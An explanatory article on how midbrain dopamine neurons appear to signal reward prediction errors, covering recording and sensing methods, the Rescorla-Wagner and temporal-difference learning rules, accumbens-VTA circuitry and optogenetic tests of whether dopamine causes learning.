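# Dopamine, reward prediction error and reinforcement learning in the brain

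## Reward, dopamine neurons and how dopamine is measured

Dopamine is a small molecule that certain neurons release to change the activity of others. In mammals, most of it comes from two neighbouring clusters of cells in the midbrain. Damage to these cells, or drugs that act on them, can alter movement, motivation and learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of many of these cells in monkeys resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Computer scientists working on reinforcement learning were already using the same quantity to train programs by trial and error. Neuroscientists have argued ever since about how closely the firing matches a reward prediction error.

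In this research, a reward is an outcome that an animal will approach, consume or work for. A primary reward, such as food for a hungry animal, drives learning without the animal first having to learn about it. Other outcomes become rewarding through experience. For example, a rat may come to work for a tone that has regularly preceded food.

### Two kinds of conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue predicts an outcome regardless of what the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. The food is the unconditioned stimulus, the signal is the conditioned stimulus (or cue), and the learned salivation is the conditioned response. In instrumental, or operant, conditioning, the animal's action produces the outcome, as when a rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and proposed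 the law of effect, under which actions become more frequent when their results are pleasant and less frequent when their results are unpleasant.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, list several regularities of Pavlovian learning. If the cue keeps appearing without the food, the response fades (extinction). If two cues appear together before the food, the more noticeable one gains most of the response (overshadowing). A new cue paired with a trained one can acquire the response, although food never follows the new cue directly (second-order conditioning). If one cue already fully predicts the food, a second cue added beside it gains almost none of the response (blocking).

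The choice of task affects what researchers can conclude from a dopamine measurement. In an instrumental task, the animal moves, exerts effort and expects reward at the same time, so a change in dopamine on the way to the food could reflect any of these. A Pavlovian task with the animal's head held still separates them better, but it doesn't involve deciding whether to work for the reward.

### Where dopamine comes from and where it goes

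The two midbrain clusters are the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and, beside it, the substantia nigra pars compacta. Their main target is the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of linked regions beneath the cortex that help select actions. The striatum has the highest concentrations of dopamine and dopamine receptors in the mammalian brain (Chantranupong, Beron and colleagues, 2023, *Dopamine and glutamate regulate striatal acetylcholine in decision-making*).

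Cells of the substantia nigra project mostly to the dorsal (upper) striatum, and VTA cells mostly to the ventral (lower) part, especially the nucleus accumbens. VTA cells also project to the prefrontal cortex and to the amygdala, a region important for emotional learning. Anatomists divide the accumbens into a core and a surrounding shell, and the dorsal striatum into a dorsomedial part nearer the midline and a dorsolateral part farther from it. Dopamine can rise in one of these places while it stays level in another. Most neurons in the striatum are D1 or D2 neurons, named after the dopamine receptor they carry.

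### Why researchers gave up the "pleasure chemical"

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain, and later work tied much of this effect to dopamine. Around 1980 Roy Wise proposed that dopamine supplies the pleasure of reward, because rats on dopamine-blocking drugs stopped working for food much as if it had lost its appeal. Dopamine is still popularly called the pleasure chemical, but later findings count against the theory. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine left still lick their lips at sugar as other rats do. Dopamine cells in trained monkeys also hardly respond to juice that the monkey fully expects, though the juice presumably tastes no worse.

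### Recording the cells

A fine electrode beside a neuron records the timing of its action potentials, or spikes, to within a fraction of a millisecond. It does not measure how much dopamine the neuron releases at the far end of its axon. It also does not show whether the cell is a dopamine neuron, which is a problem in the VTA, where dopamine neurons are mixed with neurons that release other transmitters.

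For decades researchers identified dopamine neurons by their slow firing and broad spikes. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, the cells that met these criteria had spikes averaging 2.9 milliseconds and fired about 6 times a second, compared with 1.7 milliseconds and about 14 times a second for the rest. But the criteria came from the substantia nigra, and VTA cells are harder to sort by them, according to *Diversity of Dopaminergic Neural Circuits in Response to Drug Exposure*. For *Networks of VTA Neurons Encode Real-Time Information about Uncertain Numbers of Actions*, researchers recorded 375 VTA neurons without preselection and saw no strong clusters in their electrical profiles. They labelled 155 as probable dopamine cells and, to be more conservative, limited some analyses to those that responded to reward. This lowers the risk of including other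 cell types, but it guarantees that every cell in the sample responds to reward and excludes dopamine cells that respond only to other things.

Some evidence still supports using waveform to identify dopamine neurons. The version of this method in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* selects rat neurons that dopamine-mimicking drugs silence and that a toxin aimed at dopamine cells eliminates. These tests support classifying the selected cells as dopamine neurons, but they provide less evidence about the dopamine neurons that the method misses.

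Optogenetics identifies dopamine neurons more reliably. Experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that light can switch them on or off. If only dopamine cells carry the protein, a neuron that fires promptly at each laser flash is a dopamine cell. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, tagged 27 VTA cells in rats this way. Most had long spikes, but waveform alone would have misclassified those that did not. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, combined tagging with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that record from hundreds of sites at once. They flashed light on dopamine axons in the accumbens while recording at the cell bodies in the VTA, which showed that each tagged cell was a dopamine neuron and sent its dopamine to the accumbens.

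It is hard to say how much the older selection distorted the findings. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that even in the 1997 work, only 55 to 80 percent of the recorded dopamine neurons had activity resembling prediction errors, so some variety was visible from the start. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues found much more variety when they measured VTA dopamine cells in mice steering through a virtual maze. Some cells responded to visual cues and others to movement or to the cognitive demands of the task, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*. But the maze was also far more complex than a light followed by juice, and that alone could have brought out differences that a simple task would hide.

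### Measuring release

Microdialysis collects dopamine and other molecules from the brain. Fluid flows slowly through a probe with a porous membrane, molecules diffuse in from the surrounding tissue, and the experimenter analyses the fluid that comes out. Mohebi and colleagues measured 21 transmitters and related compounds at once, more than any faster method can, but each sample took a minute to collect.

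Theorists distinguish phasic dopamine, changes lasting fractions of a second, from tonic dopamine, the level over minutes. Slow sampling by microdialysis influenced this view because it seemed to show a tonic level that rose and fell with how often rewards came. Mohebi and colleagues repeated the measurement with a fast sensor. The fast signal also followed the reward rate when averaged over one-minute bins. At full time resolution, it rose and fell quickly within each trial, and these changes matched the rat's estimated reward expectation at each moment better than they matched the reward rate. Mohebi and colleagues saw no need for a separate tonic signal to explain motivation.

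Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry uses a carbon fibre thinner than a hair. A rapid voltage sweep, usually repeated ten times a second, makes dopamine at the fibre's tip lose electrons, and the resulting current indicates how the dopamine concentration has changed. The method can follow the response to a single cue. *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum* notes that it detects falls in dopamine less well than rises. This makes it harder to test the reward prediction error theory, which predicts a dip whenever an expected reward fails to arrive. The method has also been difficult to use in the dorsolateral striatum.

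Many laboratories now use fluorescent sensors instead. A virus carries a gene into the brain for a dopamine receptor fused to a fluorescent protein, which glows more brightly when dopamine binds to the receptor. The dLight sensors are based on the D1 receptor and the GRAB-DA sensors on the D2 receptor. In fibre photometry, an implanted optical fibre delivers the light that excites the sensor and collects the light it emits. According to *Neural mechanisms of dopamine function in learning and memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, GRAB-DA binds dopamine more tightly, which helps where there is little of it, while dLight switches on and off faster and is less prone to respond to the similar molecule noradrenaline. *Distinct sub-second dopamine signaling in dorsolateral striatum* compared dLight with voltammetry in slices of mouse brain. The two methods agreed well, except in their responses to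 cocaine and other drugs that block the reuptake of dopamine.

The fibre collects light from a volume that contains many axons. Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine release in three ways, each of which samples tissue at least a tenth of a millimetre across, and dopamine may vary on a finer scale than that. If half the axons released more dopamine and the other half released less by the same amount, the trace would stay flat.

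Brightness also changes for reasons unrelated to dopamine. The fluorescent protein bleaches, the animal moves, and blood absorbs light. Yogesh, Heindorf and colleagues measured the effect of blood in *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging* (2025). They imaged plain green fluorescent protein, which does not respond to any transmitter, in the mouse cortex. When the mice began to run, the protein's apparent brightness rose by about 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a common sensor of neural activity. Much of a GRAB-DA sensor's signal in the same conditions looked like this blood-flow effect.

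Cortex is close to a worst case for fluorescent dopamine sensors because most of it gets little dopamine. *Sensitive dLight3 for imaging broad-spectrum dopamine events across brain regions* tested a newer GRAB-DA sensor in the accumbens, where light-driven firing of dopamine cells raised its signal by 31 percent at 5 pulses a second and by 104 percent at 20. When Campbell and colleagues put plain fluorescent protein there as a control, they saw small, slow fluctuations, possibly from blood flow. Blood flow is therefore a serious alternative explanation for a faint, slow change, but a poor one for a large burst after reward. Researchers usually correct for such artefacts by taking a second measurement at a wavelength of 405 nanometres, where the sensor's fluorescence should not depend on dopamine. That assumption is slightly wrong for the newer GRAB-DA sensor. In *Deletion of the sodium leak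 channel NALCN in dopamine neurons*, a drug that raised dopamine lowered the sensor's signal at 405 nanometres.

Researchers can also use light to activate dopamine cells and test what their activity causes. A flash makes all the cells that carry the light-sensitive protein fire together, possibly more strongly and for longer than any reward would. Campbell and colleagues matched their stimulation to the dopamine response to a drop of water. Mice still learned from it, but the paired odour came to evoke a dopamine response only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water. Results from much stronger stimulation may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary reward.

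The standard tools for studying dopamine in people are brain scanners. In positron emission tomography (PET), a radioactive tracer binds to dopamine receptors, and a rise in dopamine displaces some of it. The scan estimates release over tens of minutes, which is far too slow to separate the response to a cue from the response to the reward. Functional MRI takes an image every second or two, but it measures blood oxygen, which lags several seconds behind neural activity and reflects all the cells in the area. A striatal response that looks like a prediction error on functional MRI is therefore not a measurement of dopamine. Researchers have made more direct recordings in a few patients undergoing brain surgery.

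### When release departs from firing

Most theories of dopamine assume that its release in the striatum mirrors the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. This was long difficult to check because researchers mostly recorded firing in head-fixed animals during Pavlovian tasks and release in freely moving animals. Mohebi and colleagues compared the two in a single task. A rat poked its nose into a lit central port, waited for a sound, and then chose the port to the left or right. Each side port delivered a sugar pellet with its own probability, which changed over time.

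Cues quickly increased both the firing of the tagged cells and dopamine release in the accumbens core. As the rat approached a port, however, dopamine in the core rose gradually while the cells' firing did not. When rewards had been frequent, rats started trials sooner and dopamine in the core was higher, but the cells fired at the same rate as when rewards had been less frequent. So the fast responses to cues, which provide most of the evidence for prediction errors, look much the same in firing and release, while the slower rise (the "ramp") appears only in release.

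The extra dopamine may have come from other cells that the electrodes missed. Mohebi and colleagues could not exclude this, but they thought it unlikely because nobody had reported dopamine cells whose firing climbs on the approach to reward. *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons* notes that later recordings did find such cells in the VTA. Firing could therefore account for the climb in dopamine, at least in some tasks.

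Acetylcholine is the leading candidate for local control of dopamine release. The striatum's cholinergic interneurons, local cells that release acetylcholine, make up only 1 or 2 percent of the neurons there, but their fibres interweave densely with the dopamine axons. Those axons carry nicotinic receptors, which respond to both acetylcholine and nicotine. In brain slices, when many interneurons fire together, acetylcholine can trigger an action potential in the dopamine axon itself, so the axon releases dopamine without an action potential from the cell body.

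Mohebi, Collins and Berke (2023), in *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*, looked for dopamine release driven by these interneurons in living rats. Before the rat reached the central port, none of 29 tagged VTA cells fired significantly more, while interneuron activity rose at 7 of 8 recording sites and dopamine rose at 10 of 10. Blocking nicotinic receptors in the accumbens made rats complete fewer trials and start them later, as a dopamine blocker did. This shows that the receptors matter for approach, but the experiment did not measure dopamine under the drug. The most direct evidence came from activating the interneurons with flashes of blue light, which immediately raised the signal from RdLight1, a red dopamine sensor.

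That evidence is now much weaker. In *Comment on ‘Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation’*, Taniguchi, Melani and colleagues (2024) gave similar flashes to mice that had the sensor but no light-sensitive protein to drive any neuron. The sensor still brightened by about 9 percent in the accumbens, peaking after a tenth of a second and fading within a second, as it might with a real pulse of dopamine. Reserpine, a drug that keeps neurons from loading dopamine for release, abolished the natural fluctuations but not the response to the flash. Mohebi and Berke themselves co-wrote the comment.

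Results from other parts of the striatum were also evidence against a general role for acetylcholine in producing dopamine signals. In the ventrolateral striatum of mice choosing between two ports, Chantranupong and colleagues found that dopamine signals, including the response to reward, did not require acetylcholine from the interneurons. Dopamine and acetylcholine levels mostly changed in opposite directions, about a tenth of a second apart.

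Recent work suggests that acetylcholine's effect on dopamine release depends on the brain region and the task. In experiments described in SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026), Gavin Touponse and colleagues made mice perform more and more nose pokes for the same sugar reward. After hard work, acetylcholine in the accumbens rose just before the dopamine surge and amplified it through nicotinic receptors. It had no such effect after easy work, which may be why experiments that never varied effort missed it.

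Miller-Hansen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thalamus orchestrates local acetylcholine-dependent dopamine release in the learning striatum*, trained mice to stay on a rotating rod. The thalamus is a relay region that strongly excites the interneurons, and bursts of its input to the dorsomedial striatum preceded dopamine release by 100 to 150 milliseconds. This did not happen in the dorsolateral striatum of the same mice, which fits the earlier negative results from the lateral striatum. A nicotinic blocker cut the dopamine responses linked to the bursts by nearly half, but the difference was statistically significant only for the largest bursts. The responses were also bigger when little dopamine had been released in the preceding few seconds, so an experiment could easily miss the effect if dopamine had been released shortly before.

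It now seems fairly well established that the mechanism can work in a living animal. In *Cholinergic-dependent dopamine signals in mouse dorsal striatum*, stimulating inputs from the frontal cortex evoked dopamine release in the dorsomedial striatum, and a nicotinic blocker reduced it. The experimenters used red light and a green sensor, avoiding the combination that had given misleading results in the earlier work. Researchers still dispute how much of the dopamine released during ordinary behaviour arises this way, and the balance may differ between species. Shin, Goldbach and colleagues (2025), in *Local Regulation of Striatal Dopamine Release*, found that local control is mainly cholinergic in mice but in macaques depends mainly on GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory transmitter.

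## Reward prediction error

A reward prediction error can occur before any reward arrives, because it includes reward an animal newly expects as well as reward it receives. Psychologists developed the idea of a prediction error through experiments on learning, long before anyone connected it with dopamine.

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that a cue and an outcome can repeatedly occur close together in time without an animal learning to associate them, contrary to early theories of conditioning. He demonstrated this in rats through an effect called blocking. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives an example in which a rat has already learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents a sound together with the light, and food follows every time. The rat does not learn to associate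 the sound with food, because the sound adds no information.

Dudhabhate and Costa note that animals do learn about the added cue if the experimenter changes the amount of food or its sensory properties at the same time. Learning when the sensory properties change suggests that animals also learn from prediction errors that have little to do with the amount of reward, which is all that the reward prediction error covers.

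In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into a simple rule. Each cue has a weight, and the reward the animal expects is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After each trial:

error = reward − expected reward

change in the weight of each cue present = learning rate × error

The learning rate in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is a number between 0 and 1. *Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule* (Braun, 2021) shows how the rule explains several regularities of conditioning. In blocking, a light with a weight of 1 is paired with a sound with a weight of 0. Food worth 1 then produces an error of 0, so the sound's weight stays at 0. In overshadowing, both cues start at 0, and learning stops when their weights add up to 1. Equally noticeable cues end at 0.5 each; otherwise, the more noticeable cue gets a larger share. In extinction, the food stops, so the error becomes negative and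 the weights shrink. If food follows a cue on half the trials, the cue's weight hovers around 0.5.

The rule doesn't represent time within a trial, so it can't predict when the food will come or explain why an animal salivates just before it does. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning. When a tone precedes a trained light and no food follows, the reward is 0, so the tone can't gain weight. If the tone and light are treated as one compound, the error is negative and the tone's weight should fall below 0.

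### Temporal-difference learning

In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events in real time. Their temporal-difference (TD) algorithm divides a trial into successive states and gives each one a value, the total future reward expected from it:

V(now) = expected reward now + γ × expected reward one step later + γ² × expected reward two steps later, and so on

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An animal could learn these values by waiting until all the rewards had arrived and then correcting every earlier prediction, but it would have to remember which predictions to correct. The algorithm avoids this. If the values are right, the value of the present state equals the reward received now plus the discounted value of the next state. Any mismatch is the TD error, which is available one step later:

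error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) then changes by α times the error, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a cue comes on, a delay follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every value start at 0. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at 0. The errors are as follows.

| Trial | At cue onset | From cue to delay | At reward |
|---|---|---|---|
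| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, reward withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On trial 1, the only error occurs at the reward, and it raises the delay's value to 0.5. On trial 2, the transition from the cue (value 0) to the delay (value 0.5) produces an error of 0.5, although no reward arrives at that point, and this error raises the cue's value to 0.25. The reward now exceeds expectation by only 0.5, which raises the delay's value to 0.75. By trial 3, the cue has some value, so its onset also produces an error.

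Second-order conditioning follows from the same calculation. If a tone precedes the trained light, the light's onset raises the predicted value, and the resulting positive error gives value to the tone.

The error differs from reward, value and surprise, which are easy to confuse with it. In the fully trained trial, the error is 0 when the reward arrives. It is also 0 throughout the delay, although value stays at 1. Surprise has no sign, so an unexpected reward and an unexpected omission may be equally surprising even though their errors are +1 and −1. An unfamiliar picture can also be surprising, but its error is 0 if it changes nothing about the reward to come.

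### How closely dopamine firing follows the error

Schultz and colleagues compared the algorithm with recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get fruit juice. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its resting rate at the time the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light, although nothing else marked that moment. The last two rows of the table show these three results.

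In the article, 55 to 80 percent of neurons showed each kind of response, but this range doesn't establish how many showed the whole pattern. To reproduce the timing, Schultz and colleagues also had to assume that a cue starts a series of internal time markers, each with its own weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain might do this.

The simple model only partly explains what happened when the reward's timing changed. Dopamine neurons responded again when juice came half a second earlier or later than usual. They paused at the usual time if the juice was late, but not if it had come early. The model predicts a pause in both cases if its time markers keep running after an early reward. One possible explanation is that an early reward ends the monkey's expectation for that trial.

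Blocking provides a stricter test because it separates prediction error from pairing with reward. In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) taught monkeys that juice followed picture A and not picture B. They then showed A together with a new picture X, and B together with a new picture Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y preceded juice equally often, but only the juice after B and Y together was unexpected. When X and Y later appeared alone, the monkeys typically licked for about a third of a second after Y and not at all after X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y only, 16 to both, 30 to neither and none to X only.

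The responses to the juice itself also fit prediction error. Early in training with the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to juice after B and Y, and 9 of 38 to juice after A and X. Sixteen neurons responded to X, which complicates the interpretation, but 13 of them had also responded to B before juice ever followed it. Waelti and colleagues therefore thought these responses were generalised from similar rewarded pictures. The experiment shows that dopamine firing and learning are correlated when pairing is held constant. Later researchers activated dopamine neurons with light during blocking to test whether the firing causes the learning.

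The size of the response matters too, since the algorithm depends on how wrong a prediction was. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, had monkeys choose when to move their eyes to a target. The amount of water they earned depended on their timing, and the best time changed without warning about every hundred trials. For each neuron, Bayer and Glimcher looked for the weighted sum of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted firing just after the outcome. The current reward had a large positive weight, and earlier rewards had negative weights that were closer to zero the further back the reward was.

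An error-correcting rule produces this pattern. With a learning rate of 0.7, which fitted the neurons best, the expected reward is 0.7 times the last reward, plus 0.21 times the one before, plus 0.063 times the one before that, and so on. The error is the current reward minus this sum. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons and explained an average of 29 percent of the variation in firing. Bayer and Glimcher included only cells that responded to unexpected liquid, so the share of all dopamine neurons affected by reward history may be lower.

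When outcomes were much worse than expected, the dopamine neurons fell silent however large the shortfall was, so their firing rate no longer tracked the size of the prediction error. They fired about five times a second at rest, so the 150-millisecond window that Bayer and Glimcher analysed would normally contain less than one spike, leaving little room for a decrease. Most of the negative errors also came from trials with no water at all, which made it hard to compare small and large shortfalls. The length of the pause in firing could still carry information that a spike count in a fixed window misses.

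Dopamine neurons can raise their firing rate much further than they can lower it, which can mislead anyone who averages over trials. If reward follows a cue half the time, positive and negative errors should cancel out. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) showed in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that this asymmetry stops them from cancelling in firing rates, so the average climbs towards the time of the reward. Other researchers had taken such a climb as a signal of uncertainty within each trial.

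The TD algorithm also requires expectation to subtract from a dopamine neuron's response to reward, rather than divide it. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes to a large unexpected reward and 4 to a small one. Subtracting 3 spikes would reduce these responses to 7 and 1, while halving them would give 5 and 2. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, varied when mice expected a reward and found that VTA dopamine neurons subtract. Neighbouring neurons that release GABA contribute to this subtraction by inhibiting the dopamine neurons when the mouse expects a reward.

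Most of these results concern the response to a single reward, and a Rescorla-Wagner error would explain many of them. A task with several steps tests TD learning more specifically, because value must combine several future rewards. The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes such a task, in which the expected future reward was highest in the middle of the sequence. The responses of monkey dopamine neurons rose and fell with the TD error across the steps.

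### Whether the response moves gradually from reward to cue

In the worked example, the error moves from the reward to the cue through the delay between them. The three errors in each rewarded trial always add up to 1, so any decrease at the reward is matched by an increase earlier in the trial. For years researchers saw the dopamine response shrink at the reward and grow at the cue, but didn't see it at the times in between. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported that the response does move gradually earlier in the trial as mice learn, in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release in the ventral striatum.

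An earlier study of mice, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, is harder to reconcile with the simple algorithm. In dopamine axons of the ventral striatum, the response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, about as fast as the mice learned to lick in anticipation, but the response to the odour that predicted the reward took weeks to grow. Part of the missing error might have been spread thinly over the delay between odour and reward, where it would be hard to detect, but it seems unlikely to have stayed there for weeks.

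A gradual shift is good evidence for the step-by-step form of TD learning. Its absence would not rule out TD learning in general, because some versions update several recent states after each error. In those versions, the cue gains value almost at once, with little error between the cue and the reward.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, write that the original theory is probably too simple. Dopamine also rises as animals approach a reward, responds to sensory and motor features, and influences which action an animal chooses. Gershman and colleagues argue that a modified prediction error can explain all three findings, and experiments that teleport mice along a virtual track support this explanation of the rise. They accept that some other findings seem to need a different kind of explanation.

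### How a circuit could compute the error

To compute a TD error, a circuit has to subtract the value predicted a moment ago from the value predicted now and add any reward. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida (2017) concluded in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error* that dopamine neurons do this calculation themselves instead of receiving the result from elsewhere. It remained unclear how the neurons could compare predictions from two different moments.

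Campbell and colleagues looked for the answer in the loop between the nucleus accumbens and the VTA. Natural rewards set off learning in many parts of the brain, so the team trained mice by stimulating dopamine axons in the lateral accumbens instead of giving a reward. On each trial, a mouse smelled one of two odours for a second. Half a second after one odour ended, light activated the axons on 75 percent of that odour's trials. Nothing followed the other odour.

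Over weeks of training, dopamine release in the lateral accumbens took on the main features of a TD error. It rose at the trained odour and dipped when the stimulation did not come. The rise in response to the stimulation was about 12 percent smaller when the odour had predicted it. The dip came later in mice that had learned to expect the stimulation later. The learned responses were small, perhaps because the stimulation affected only one side of the brain. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may also have lacked something that normally accompanies a natural reward.

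They then recorded from neurons in the lateral accumbens. Many of these fired more after the trained odour than after the other, and the difference lasted through the trial, as a value signal should, without the rise and dip seen in dopamine. Measuring D1 and D2 neurons separately showed that the change came from the D1 neurons. These did not respond to the dopamine stimulation itself when lamps masked the visible flash, so their activity reflected the prediction and not the outcome. The evidence on cell type is fairly thin, because the D1 neurons' preference for the trained odour fell just short of statistical significance in seven mice, although D1 neurons did differ significantly from D2 neurons in six other mice.

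If D1 neurons carry value, driving them artificially should produce a TD error in the dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues tried this in untrained mice with seven patterns of light:

- steady pulses at 20 a second, for one second or for two
- a ramp from 0 up to 40 pulses a second, or from 40 down to 0
- three seconds of steady pulses at 5, 10 or 20 a second

The D1 neurons followed each pattern closely, while dopamine responded to changes in the pattern. Dopamine rose when steady stimulation began and dipped when it ended. The downward ramp, which began abruptly, caused a large burst and then a long dip. The upward ramp caused a smaller rise and a sharp dip when it stopped. The spikes of tagged VTA neurons showed the same responses, so the calculation happens before dopamine release. The initial burst was unexpected because D1 neurons are inhibitory. They probably excite dopamine neurons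 indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that inhibit dopamine neurons, but the experiments did not identify the route.

A biphasic filter describes the whole transformation. At each moment, the filter gives a positive weight to the D1 activity of the last instant and a negative weight to the activity slightly before it, then adds them up. The result is roughly value now minus value a moment ago. Between rewards, the TD error in continuous time is:

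error = rate of change of V + (ln γ) × V

When γ is 1, ln γ is 0 and the error is the rate of change, so steady D1 activity should leave dopamine at its resting level. When γ is below 1, ln γ is negative and steady activity should push dopamine below that level, by more when the activity is stronger. Campbell and colleagues saw the second pattern. A discounted value should grow as a reward gets closer, so a value that holds steady produces a negative error.

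The filter, fitted to six patterns at a time, predicted the seventh. Its predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation in dopamine release and 69 percent of the variation in the average firing of 55 tagged neurons. A model that ignored γ did worse, and more complex models did no better. Only two mice provided the simultaneous recordings of D1 neurons and dopamine release, but 13 others showed the same dopamine responses to the first four patterns.

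The filter also gives an estimate of the discount factor, γ. The larger the filter's negative part is relative to its positive part, the more steeply the circuit discounts future rewards. The firing of the tagged neurons gave a γ of 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for 53 percent of its full value and a reward three seconds away for about 15 percent. An earlier study of mice waiting for cued rewards found 0.56, but another found about 0.9. It is therefore uncertain whether this circuit determines how patient an animal is, and Campbell and colleagues did not test choices between sooner and later rewards.

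One experiment tested whether the loop matters for natural rewards. Six mice learned to expect water after an odour, and the lateral accumbens was then silenced with muscimol, a drug that mimics GABA. The dopamine neurons responded more to the predicted water and less to the odour, while their response to unpredicted water hardly changed. This is what should happen if the drug removes part of the value that the dopamine neurons subtract. Responses to new odours did not change, so the drug had not weakened responses to smells in general. The dip after an omitted reward should also have become shallower, but it did not change detectably. The experiment measured calcium in the cells, which may be a poor guide to short pauses in firing.

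*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports further limitations raised by researchers outside the team. Kauê Costa pointed out that the training changed the animals' facial movements, and that a change in their choices would be stronger evidence. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have been involved. Vijay Namboodiri said the results do not completely rule out his rival theory, in which dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a recent cause. That theory also involves a difference between successive values. Nathaniel Daw noted that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The stimulation experiments could not address this because they activated the dopamine axons directly, bypassing the r in the equation.

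## Whether dopamine causes learning

Dopamine could follow reward prediction errors closely and still not cause learning. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, almost all the evidence from before optogenetics was correlational, because researchers couldn't switch dopamine neurons on or off both quickly and selectively.

A teaching signal changes what an animal has stored, and so changes what it does later. In the learning rules described above, each change in value is the learning rate times the error. If dopamine is the error, it sets both the direction and the size of the change, so a burst raises value and a pause lowers it. Dopamine might instead act as a reward, which is only one of the quantities used to calculate the error and stops causing learning once the animal expects it. It might set the learning rate, which affects the size of updates but not their direction. Or it might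 affect only present behaviour, for example by making an animal lick sooner, and leave stored values unchanged.

Self-stimulation can't separate these possibilities. A rat might press a lever for dopamine because it is rewarding, because it acts as an error, or partly because it makes the rat more active. The argument that dopamine teaches as an error therefore needs four premises:

1. Dopamine tracks reward prediction errors.
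2. Adding dopamine where no error is due produces learning.
3. Removing dopamine where an error is due prevents learning.
4. Dopamine acts in these experiments as an error, and not as a reward or a prediction of value.

The recordings in monkeys and mice support the first premise, with the exceptions already described. The others require experiments that change dopamine.

### Adding and removing dopamine

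Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested the second premise with blocking, in which an added cue should gain no value because the animal already expects the reward and there is no prediction error. They activated VTA dopamine neurons with light just as the reward arrived, and the animals later responded to the added cue, as Starkweather and Uchida (2021) describe in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*. Steinberg and colleagues also found that stimulation slowed extinction when they replaced a sugar reward with water or gave nothing. Keiflin and colleagues later found that stimulation had effects similar to those of a larger reward, which also prevents blocking.

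A natural reward that is better than expected makes dopamine neurons fire faster for only about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, imitated this burst in mice and found it was enough to reinforce an action. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, two cues predicted the same juice, but one also predicted stimulation of dopamine neurons. These neurons came to respond more to that cue, and the monkeys' choices showed that it had gained value.

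Maes and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of removing dopamine in second-order conditioning. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes how rats first learned that a tone predicted food, and then saw a light followed by the tone. When the experimenters silenced VTA dopamine neurons during the change from light to tone, when the error should occur, the light prompted less food seeking.

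Chang and colleagues (2016) inhibited dopamine neurons to imitate a negative prediction error. As Starkweather and Uchida explain, the animals learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. When the cues appeared together, six pellets followed, so the animals got what they expected. The experimenters inhibited the neurons while the animals ate the last three. They also kept presenting one cue alone with its usual three pellets, which maintained its value. The animals later responded less to the other cue, as if they had received less food than expected.

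### Error, value or reward

Dopamine neurons' response to a trained cue could carry either a prediction of the coming reward or the error caused by the cue's unexpected arrival. Maes and colleagues tested this with blocking. They presented a trained cue for several seconds, then a new cue, then the usual reward, and inhibited dopamine neurons at the start of the trained cue. If the response carries the prediction, removing it should make the reward surprising again and allow the new cue to gain value. If the response is an error, the stored prediction should survive and blocking should still occur. Blocking still occurred, as expected if the response is an error.

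This supports the error account, but Starkweather and Uchida point out that the inhibition was brief, so a value signal might have recovered before the new cue appeared. Maes and colleagues did not record dopamine, so they couldn't check how the inhibition affected it.

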